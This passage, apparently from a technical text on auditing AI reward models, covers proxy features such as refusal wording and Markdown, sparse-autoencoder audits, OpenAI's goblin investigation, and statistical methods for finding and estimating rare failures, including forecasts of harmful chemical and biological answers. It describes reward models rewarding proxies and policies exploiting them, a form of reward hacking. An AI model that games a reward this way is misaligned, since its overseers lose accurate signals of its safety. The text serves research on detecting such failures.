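The exact odds ratio of 161 means little. The share of held-out responses with this pattern that were preferred rounds to 100%, at two decimal places. If none was rejected, the ordinary odds ratio is infinite, so the calculation presumably used a correction, such as the common one of adding one half to each count. For example, if 20 responses contain the pattern and all are preferred, while 100 of the other 500 are preferred, the corrected odds ratio is about 163. If one of the 400 rejected responses also contained the pattern, it would be about 54.

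The pattern arises because the harmless response to a request for somebody's private details is usually to decline, and language models tend to decline with the same few phrases. The phrases therefore correlate with safety, but safety depends on whether the response does harm. A response can apologise and still give the person's address, or it can decline safely without any of the usual phrases.

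The averaging rule from the warehouse shows what a reward model could learn from such data. In the held-out data, 89% of the responses with apologetic language were preferred. Given the odds ratio of 25.5, this implies that about 24% of the responses without it were preferred. A model whose only feature was apologetic language would therefore give any apologetic response an 89% chance of being preferred, even one that apologized just before giving the address, while giving a safe refusal without apologetic language only about a 24% chance.

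None of this shows that any particular reward model has learned the wording, because the researchers didn't test one on these patterns. Their classifier results show how far a model can differ from its data. The direction of a pattern can also be misleading. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words were usually rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4, which is the opposite of the familiar length bias. A reward model that favours long answers would do badly there.

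The finding does show a weakness in the benchmark. A reward model that scored only refusal wording would choose correctly whenever the preferred response contained it and the rejected one did not. Success on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises harm. The four-way test, with harm and apology as the two properties, would check directly whether it does.

### Reading features with sparse autoencoders

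Searches of scores and data treat the reward model as a closed box. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look inside. It rewrites the model's internal activity h as a sum of many possible features,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature for the text in question. Training minimises

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

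The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. An auditor can then try to name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SteerRM* to find features that respond to Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. A language model wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with the markup and one without. For every feature, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity within the pairs, and they favoured features with a large and consistent difference. Most of the top 100 features were in the first few layers of the network. The researchers selected ten features and set them to zero while the reward model was scoring.

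They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the formatting of right and wrong answers separately. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which the models preferred the right answer.

| Answer with the better formatting | Original models | Ten features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (Easy) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither (Normal) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Wrong answer (Hard) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

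Removing the features raised accuracy by 7.3 points in the hard comparisons and lowered it by 5.1 points in the easy ones. We would expect both changes if the models had been relying on formatting. But the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so most of the effect of formatting remained. The remaining effect may come from other features or from later layers, where the autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activity poorly. The researchers had used autoencoders trained on the underlying language model, not on the reward models.

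Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses without an autoencoder reduced accuracy much more. Overall accuracy fell from 66–71% to 48–60%, close to guessing. Two reward models can also contain the same feature and use it quite differently. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in one reward model and removed them from another, called Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones.

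This method corrects scores for a bias that the researchers had named before they started, so it does not discover new proxies. They used the pairs to choose which features to examine. An auditor with no particular bias in mind would have to read through the features and rely on their labels, which can be wrong. One of the selected features responded to the asterisks that mark bold text, but an automatic labeller described it as representing "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor looking for formatting features could easily have missed it.

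*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an autoencoder finds known attributes. The researchers trained it on the differences in internal activity between preferred and rejected responses, then looked for the feature that best tracked each attribute on a list that included length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average correlation was only 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. It rose to 0.55 when they used measured attributes and controlled rewrites to assign one feature to each attribute during training. Since an ordinary autoencoder can represent even known attributes this poorly, an auditor who finds no feature labelled as a given proxy shouldn't conclude that the proxy is absent.

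Their method then edits the weights that turn the reward model's internal activity into a score, reducing them along the direction in which that activity varies with the attribute. The edit is nearly the same projection that removed the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent, but its strength is adjustable. Calculating the direction from the attribute's variation across responses improved accuracy by 6 to 16 points, depending on the benchmark, while using the direction that the autoencoder itself assigned to the attribute improved it by only about half a point.

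For a new dataset, the method ranks the listed attributes by how strongly the original score varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which responses people prefer. With 100 examples from each subset, its selection matched the one made with the full data in 89% of trials. On one benchmark, its selection included the best available edit in 86% of cases.

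Combining several edits raised the reward models' average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on comparisons in which style conflicts with the human preference, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is only about the level of guessing. A small language model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. A separate language model rated the last set slightly higher for quality.

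Some researchers build a new reward model on sparse features instead of inspecting an existing one. Sun and colleagues mention SARM as an example and note that it requires retraining or changes to the architecture. The new model's scores may be easier to explain, but this approach doesn't reveal the proxies in a reward model already in use.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for an unlisted proxy in a reward that had already shaped a public product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

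With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had become more popular in general, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

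The instruction partly explained the habit, but the habit grew from one model to the next, which suggested that training was amplifying it. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

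Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. A test with matched pairs would be stronger, because an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. That playfulness, rather than the word itself, may have raised the score. Replacing only the creature in each output would have distinguished the two explanations. The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the score differences were.

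The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one to the other. It also explained that later training could reinforce the habit, because the reward makes outputs with the word more common, some of those outputs become examples for the next round of training, and the model learns the word from them directly. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

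OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy option. For Codex, the company added an instruction to avoid creature words, which suppressed the habit in that product but did not remove it from the model.

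An unwanted mention of a goblin may irritate a user, but it doesn't make an answer dangerous, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the word served as a proxy for safety in the reward. The case shows that a reward can favour a feature its designers never intended, and that the resulting habit can appear where the reward never applied and persist in a later model. A harmful habit might spread in the same way, but the investigation didn't test that, and one case can't establish how often this happens.

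It also gives little evidence about whether people would notice a more serious proxy. Goblins are conspicuous and easy to count, and it still took two investigations to find the cause. If a reward had favoured answers that leave out a necessary warning, users would have had no strange word to report. An auditor could find that fault only by first working out which answers needed a warning.

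## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Finding an example of a rare failure and estimating how often it happens are separate tasks. One example completes the search, however the auditor found it. An estimate has to count every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, including kinds that are hard to reach. A method can therefore be excellent at finding failures but poor at estimating their frequency.

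### What a test without failures proves

The simplest method is to run the system n times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 is ln 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. A thousand runs without a failure therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 independent runs without a failure, or about 474,000 if the test plan allows for one failure.

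In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show how many runs it can take to find a rare failure by plain sampling. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 runs. The trained robot fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They also used plain sampling to compare 50 versions of the robot saved during training. 36 of the versions never fell during the test, so it gave no basis for choosing among them.

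The 3/n limit covers only what the test counts as a failure. Suppose a warehouse test records a failure whenever the original reward model deducts at least 5 points. That model deducts only 0.01 points for a person off the walkways, so the robot could brush past them throughout 300,000 runs and still pass. Engineers who forgot to include people in the feature set may well forget them in the failure label too, and extra runs would not reveal the omission. Every method in this section has the same weakness, because each requires someone to define a failure and describe the states that can occur.

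### Importance sampling in the warehouse

Importance sampling tests rare states more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Each test state gets a weight:

weight = probability in ordinary operation / probability in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed states / number of test states

Suppose the engineers have added a person detector to the warehouse reward model, and the auditor wants to know how often the model still misses a nearby person. The auditor fills half of the test set with states in which a person is off the walkways and draws the other half at random from all other states.

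| | Share of the log | Share of the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person off the walkways | 0.08% | 50% | 0.0016 |
| All other states | 99.92% | 50% | 1.9984 |

In a test of 1,000 states, the model misses 50 of the 500 people off the walkways and makes no mistakes in the other 500 states. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0016 / 1,000, or 8 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about 700,000 states for the same relative precision, and a plain sample of 1,000 states would have a 92% chance of containing no failures.

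But this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model also misses people standing behind a trolley on the walkways, and this happens in 20 of every 100,000 states. The true failure rate is then 28 in 100,000. The 500 ordinary test states have about a 90% chance of containing none of these cases, so the auditor will usually report 8 in 100,000, with the same small standard error. In the remaining tests, a single such failure adds 200 in 100,000 to the estimate. The method is right on average over many tests, but an auditor who runs the test once will probably get an underestimate with a misleadingly small standard error.

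An auditor can guard against this by reporting a separate limit for each half of the test. With no failures in 500 ordinary states, up to 3/500, or 0.6%, of ordinary states could still be failures. The estimate is therefore about 8 failures in 100,000 from people off the walkways, but there could be as many as 600 in 100,000 from everything else. If the test distribution leaves out some kind of state, the estimate will omit its failures however large the test is.

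The weights are also uncertain. The 0.08% figure comes from eight logged states, and even if these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.035% to 0.16%. That uncertainty alone would put the failure rate from people off the walkways between about 3 and 16 in 100,000. The staged scenes also have to resemble the real ones. If the auditor uses standing dummies but most real people off the walkways are crouching, the weights correct for how often people are there but not for how hard they are to detect.

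### Learned failure predictors

In the warehouse example, the auditor already knew which states to oversample, whereas Uesato and colleagues trained a network to identify such states. Their failure predictor estimates the chance that an agent will fail from a given starting situation, such as the shape of a racetrack or a robot's initial pose. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they trained the predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. This works if the weaker versions fail in similar situations, even if they fail much more often.

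To search for a failure, the method draws many random starting situations and runs the agent only from the one the predictor rates most dangerous. If the agent succeeds, the method draws a new set. The researchers tested this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, racing car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
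| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, racing car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of getting within a factor of three of the true rate. For the humanoid, the predictor made searching about 3,100 times as efficient, but estimation only 34 times as efficient. With the predictor, finding the first fall took about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours by plain sampling.

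A simpler method is to replay the situations in which the agent failed during training. For the humanoid, this typically found a failure after about 10,000 runs. But one agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others, so replaying them would never have found a failure.

To estimate how often failures occur, the researchers used the predictor to choose an importance-sampling distribution. They drew starting situations at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. For example, they would keep a situation rated 0.04 a fifth of the time and one rated 0.0001 a hundredth of the time. A failure in the second situation would therefore count 20 times as much in the estimate as a failure in the first.

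If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as nearly safe, the test will rarely include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be smaller than it might seem, because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities. They also suggest running a plain test alongside the guided one and using the plain test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

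A failure predictor can also learn a proxy. Suppose earlier warehouse robots came too close to people mainly on the walkways, because most of the people were there. A predictor trained on the robots' records might rate walkways as dangerous and open floor as safe, and so direct tests away from cases where someone is crouching between the shelves.

### Making the environment work against the policy

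A stress test can also control what happens after the start. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) test policies in environments where the same action can have several outcomes. Their search follows the policy's actions but chooses among the possible outcomes, favouring the one that brings the situation closest to a written definition of "unsafe". If several outcomes look equally close, it searches further ahead. In the warehouse, such a search might make a worker step towards the robot instead of away from it.

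This biased search found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random. But the runs do not show how often failures happen, because the search doesn't account for how unlikely the chosen outcomes are. The search also has to include people among the possible outcomes, and the definition of "unsafe" has to cover them.

Jain and colleagues next check whether an unsafe run was avoidable, meaning that some policy could have stayed safe from the same state. A crash is avoidable if the agent accelerates towards a wall, but not if another car would hit the agent's car whatever the agent did. They then work backwards through the run to find the decision that took the agent from a state where safety was still possible to one where it might not be. An auditor can check whether a learned value function scored that decision above a safe alternative in the same state. If it did, the function may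 have caused the failure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) evaluates policies from states saved earlier in training as well as from the usual starting states. This can expose weaknesses in states that ordinary runs seldom reach. Its statistical check keeps the estimate within a chosen margin of the true value at a chosen confidence level, for example within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That margin is useful for common failures, but it is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. For rare failures, an auditor needs an estimate that is accurate to within a chosen factor of the true rate, as in Uesato and colleagues' tests.

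### Training a policy to expose the reward model's errors

An auditor can also train a policy against the reward model in simulation and inspect the states it tends to reach. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot revealed an error of this kind when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head. This method can be much faster than checking the log. In the warehouse, the packing-area policy spends 25% of its time near people off the walkways, so an auditor needs only 11 random states from its runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such state, compared with about 3,740 from the log.

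The open-floor policy has the same learned score but spends only 5% of its time near such people, so the auditor would have to check 59 of its states. Since training could produce either policy, the auditor should train several policies from different starting points. The simulator has to include people off the walkways, and the auditor must label the states without using the reward model's score.

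A policy trained to maximise the score finds states that the model overrates. To find states that the model wrongly penalises, such as empty walkways, the auditor would have to train another policy to minimise the score.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimisation can produce both false alarms and missed failures. It may find a behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss one because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before finding the best input. The share of bad states in an optimised policy's runs is that policy's failure rate and doesn't show how often another policy would fail.

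### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures that have not appeared in a test. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure small elicitation probabilities even if no harmful answer appears in the test, for example by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful sentence.

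Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that its largest values often follow a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c / nᵏ

where c and k are constants, which they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose Q is 0.0003 at one request in 100 and 0.018 at one in 1,000. The values of −ln Q are about 8 and 4, so each tenfold increase in n halves them. The forecast is then about 0.14 at one request in 10,000 and 0.37 at one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests might show no harmful answers, while the forecast would suggest that some requests in a larger deployment produce one more than a third of the time.

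A rare failure also becomes likely over enough requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 95%.

To test their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger ones. As a baseline, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities in each sample, not just the highest. The table gives the average errors as factors, so an error of 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

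| Quantity forecast | Error from the highest values | Error from the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts have large errors but may still help distinguish risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. Of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

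The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work beyond that range but did not test this. They also assumed that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests, which may not hold if attackers change their requests in response to the model.

Extrapolation also requires the test sample to contain some sign of the larger errors outside it. If a sample for the original warehouse reward model includes nobody off the walkways, the largest missed penalty is 0.1 points, for people on the walkways. Nothing in the sample suggests that the model would miss 9.99 points as soon as someone stepped off.

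### Estimating very unlikely outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token, when the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain the true frequencies, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs.

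Some of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then corrected the estimate for favouring those inputs. The researchers compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which estimates the token's probability from the model's internal activity without needing an input that produces it.

The main version of activation extrapolation splits the activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It can fail because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. If both tend to take extreme values on the same inputs, the method may give far too low a probability.

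They scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The measure penalises underestimates more heavily, giving a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. The results come from small models and single tokens, so they don't show how accurately these methods would estimate how often a large model gives harmful answers.

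Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, extend this kind of estimate to whole responses and need no access to the model's internal activity. They looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition. Their method approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For a model called OLMo-3-7B, they started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 479 tokens. They then made small changes to those prompts, keeping only changes whose responses still reached 479 tokens. In this new set, the longest tenth had at least 992 tokens. They repeated the step once more, and 38.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is

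0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385

which took 2,800 responses. The researchers compared their method with plain sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. The average estimates all fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check in this way.

The method works because length increases gradually, which shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Uesato and colleagues had rejected similar methods because a fall either happens or doesn't. An auditor of the warehouse model could use the robot's distance from the nearest person as a gradual measure, but only if the test records where people are.

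The estimates also depended heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues built prompts by choosing random points in a language model's internal representation of tokens and taking the nearest real tokens. Using the same definition of failure in both tests, they estimated that Nemotron-9B's probability of giving an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own tokens and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's tokens. They therefore present their figures as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as estimates of what users would experience.

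### Conformal verification of safety values

Conformal prediction uses errors on a random sample to set a statistical limit on errors in new cases from the same distribution. In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) apply it to a learned safety value function. A value of zero or less is supposed to mean that the robot will stay safe. Because the function makes mistakes, they accept only states with values below a stricter threshold, such as −0.3.

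To check a threshold, they draw N independent states from those it accepts, run the learned controller from each and count the failures, k. The standard binomial calculation then finds the smallest ε for which

Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the controller stays safe when starting from at least a fraction 1 − ε of the accepted states. If there are no failures, the sum has only one term, and ε is about 3/N for 95% confidence. For example, if 3,000 runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of the accepted states are safe. With two failures, that bound drops to 99.79%.

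The formula in the paper, read literally, stops the sum one term earlier. If the sample contained no failures, that formula would allow any ε, however small the sample, so an auditor should use the version above. The guarantee assumes that the threshold was chosen in advance, so an auditor who tries several thresholds and keeps one that passes should test it again on new states.

The guarantee applies to the share of states that are safe, so any particular state could still be unsafe. In the warehouse, a guarantee that 99.9% of all states are safe would still allow a failure in every state with a person off the walkways, because those make up only 0.08%. To cover those states, the auditor would need a separate test on about 3,000 of them, sampled independently.

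The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting states. If the tester draws them evenly from the whole floor but the robot usually starts beside the packing area, the share of safe starts in practice may be lower than the guaranteed share. The calculation also takes as given a definition of failure and a model of how the robot moves. If the definition includes collisions with shelves and walls but not people, the theorem still holds, but a run that passes dangerously close to someone counts as safe.

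Ahmed and Begum (2026) state such limits in *TAIL-Safe*. Their safety function for a robot arm combines three criteria: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. They trained the function on about 500 simulated runs per task, in which they moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees. They claim only an empirical assurance within those ranges, provided that the lighting doesn't hide the object completely. A wet glass could meet all three criteria and still slip from the gripper.

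The familiarity score may give some warning of states outside the training data. But it measures how unusual the camera's picture is, so it can't detect a danger that doesn't change the picture. The warehouse's walkway sensor has the same limitation.

### Failures missing from the label

To find an unlisted safety property, auditors need evidence from outside the test. They can get it from incident review, which starts with real accidents, near misses and complaints. For each one, the auditor checks whether the state description could represent what happened and whether the failure label would have counted it. If a worker reports that the robot passed close by while she was crouching between two shelves, but the label recorded no failure, the 300,000 successful runs are no longer evidence that the robot is safe around people. The auditor has to correct the label and repeat the test.

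Incident reports are a poor measure of frequency because people report only what they notice. A worker may never know that a robot passed half a metre behind her. Independent labellers can find some of these cases by watching a random sample of real footage and describing anything the robot should have avoided. They shouldn't see the function's scores or the existing list of failures, since the list might limit what they look for.

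The 3/n limit also applies here. If labellers watch 300 independent clips and find no new kind of failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of clips contain a new kind that the labellers would recognise. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 clips. The limit for unlisted failures may therefore remain loose even when an automated test gives a strict limit for listed ones.

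Comparing the two sources gives a rough estimate of how many near misses both have missed. Suppose staff report 12 near misses in a month, labellers who watch all the month's footage find 20, and 4 appear in both lists. The labellers found 4 of the 12 reported cases, or a third. If the two sources are independent, the labellers' 20 cases are also about a third of all near misses, so the total is about 60. The two lists contain 28 different cases, which leaves about 32 that nobody found. With only 4 cases in common, this estimate is very uncertain. It will also be too low if staff and labellers tend to miss the same events, such as a robot passing someone who is hidden behind a shelf.

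## Repairing the feature set and deciding whether it is fit for use

The original warehouse reward model deducts almost nothing for a person off the walkways and nearly the full penalty for an empty walkway. Engineers can try to repair it by measuring people directly, adding discordant cases to the training data, removing the walkway sensor, or keeping several possible rewards and acting on the most cautious one. The table gives the average score after each repair. The correct scores are −10, −10 and 0.

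| Repair | Person on a walkway | Person off the walkways | Empty walkway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.9 | −0.01 | −9.9 |
| Add a detector that catches 95% of people | −9.9 | −9.5 | −8.3 |
| Add 200 people off the walkways to the data, with the same sensor | −9.9 | −0.25 | −9.9 |
| Remove the walkway sensor, with no detector | −1.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Add the detector and remove the walkway sensor | −9.5 | −9.5 | −0.12 |
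| Add a perfect detector and use the worst of several rewards | −10 | −10 | −10 |

### Measuring the safety property directly

Suppose the new detector catches 95% of people and never gives a false alarm. Of the eight people off the walkways in 10,000 states, it misses 0.4 on average, so missed people become twenty times rarer. Each remaining miss is still as bad as before. Off the walkways, a reading of "nobody" is wrong in 0.4 of 7,992.4 cases, so the function learns a penalty of 0.0005 for that reading and leaves out 9.9995 of the 10 points.

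The detector also misses 99 of the 1,980 people on the walkways. Only 20 walkway states are empty, so when the detector reports nobody on a walkway, there is still an 83% chance that somebody is there, and the function deducts 8.3 points. This deduction protects the people the detector misses, but the robot will still avoid empty walkways.

As with a probe, engineers should measure the detection rate separately for people off the walkways, because a detector could miss all eight of them and still catch 99.6% of people overall.

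False alarms also shrink the learned penalty. As with labelling errors, one per thousand empty states is enough to make false alarms as common as real detections off the walkways, and the function then learns a penalty of only 4.9 points when the detector reports someone there. A fixed rule that deducts all 10 points at every detection would avoid this, but would cause about eight needless stops in 10,000 states.

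### Adding cases in which the proxy and the property disagree

Adding discordant cases can't help if the features don't distinguish them from other cases. With only the walkway sensor, adding 200 people off the walkways raises the learned penalty there from 0.01 to 0.25 points, but the penalty also rises for empty floor.

With a perfect detector, the same 200 cases make the function learn to distinguish the detector from the walkway sensor about eight times as fast, though they make up only 2% of the enlarged log. In the earlier calculation, a weighted sum learned this distinction about 800 times more slowly than it learned the combined effect of the detector and the sensor.

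A small share of discordant cases can also have a large effect in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in 2% of levels made agents much less likely to run past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares helped more. A maze game needed more variation. The researchers placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and agents kept using that corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

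In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end scored about the same when the researchers made it invisible, so they had apparently been collecting coins placed elsewhere by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

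Discordant cases can also be present in training but too rare to affect what the agent learns. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could collect shields for protection. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps nearly always had monsters nearby. In longer tests, they kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had seen enough monster-free situations to avoid this.

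More recent work suggests choosing the training levels deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods that favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, these methods trained the agent more often on levels with the cheese elsewhere, and sometimes corrected its goal. With random sampling, the agent got low returns no matter how widely the researchers spread the cheese in those levels. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

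Engineers also have to anticipate which features need to vary. Shah and colleagues call this a core difficulty, because many features never change during training. If all the staged people in the warehouse were standing, for example, the function might learn to penalise only upright shapes.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent's goal in *CoinRun* without any rewards from the new levels. The agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels.

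| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate reward that a person chose | 71.70% |

The person chose a candidate by comparing just one typical image for each. This correction takes very little human effort, but the agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, and two of the five authors worked for the company Aligned AI. The method also needs images of the new situations, so it can't resolve a discordant case that nobody has recorded.

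For a critic trained by temporal-difference learning, adding staged cases also brings back the risk of divergence described earlier.

### Removing or penalising the proxy

Without the walkway sensor, the original model has no inputs and gives every state the average score of −1.99. The robot then has no reason to avoid a busy walkway. The proxy was the model's only signal of the hazard, and it worked for 1,980 of the 1,988 people in the log.

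Removing the walkway sensor can do harm even after engineers have added the 95% detector. In 10,000 states, the detector misses 99 people on the walkways. Their penalty was 8.3 points because of the sensor, and it falls to 0.12 without it. The number of people with almost no penalty therefore rises from 0.4 to 99.4, about 250 times as many. The operator might still regard the change as a success, because the robot stops avoiding empty walkways.

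Removing a proxy is safe when the remaining features measure the property so well that the proxy adds no information about it. If the detector were perfect, removing the walkway sensor would lose no information about people, and the function would have to use the detector.

A penalty on the proxy's weight is a milder option. In the earlier example with a perfect detector and no discordant cases, the smallest weights that fitted the data gave the walkway nine tenths of the penalty. If training penalises the square of the walkway weight κ times as heavily as that of the detector weight, the walkway's share becomes

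9 / (9 + κ)

With κ = 81, the shares are reversed, and the function deducts 9 of the 10 points for a person off the walkways.

Methods that remove everything associated with a proxy can also remove factors that matter. When the spurious attribute is known, Ng and colleagues define the genuine factors as those statistically independent of it, and train the reward model on those factors alone. In the warehouse, the presence of a person is strongly associated with the walkway, so the method would treat it as spurious too. Engineers could avoid this by first staging enough scenes to make people equally common on and off the walkways.

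The same problem arises in language models when correct answers are longer or better formatted for good reason. For example, removing formatting features with sparse autoencoders made reward models less accurate when the correct answer was also better formatted.

### Inverse reward design

Engineers can also keep every reward that is consistent with the evidence and have the robot avoid states where some of them predict serious harm. Max-min training does this for rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. Occupancy penalties limit how far the policy moves from familiar states. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the environment where the designer tested the reward.

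They treat the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

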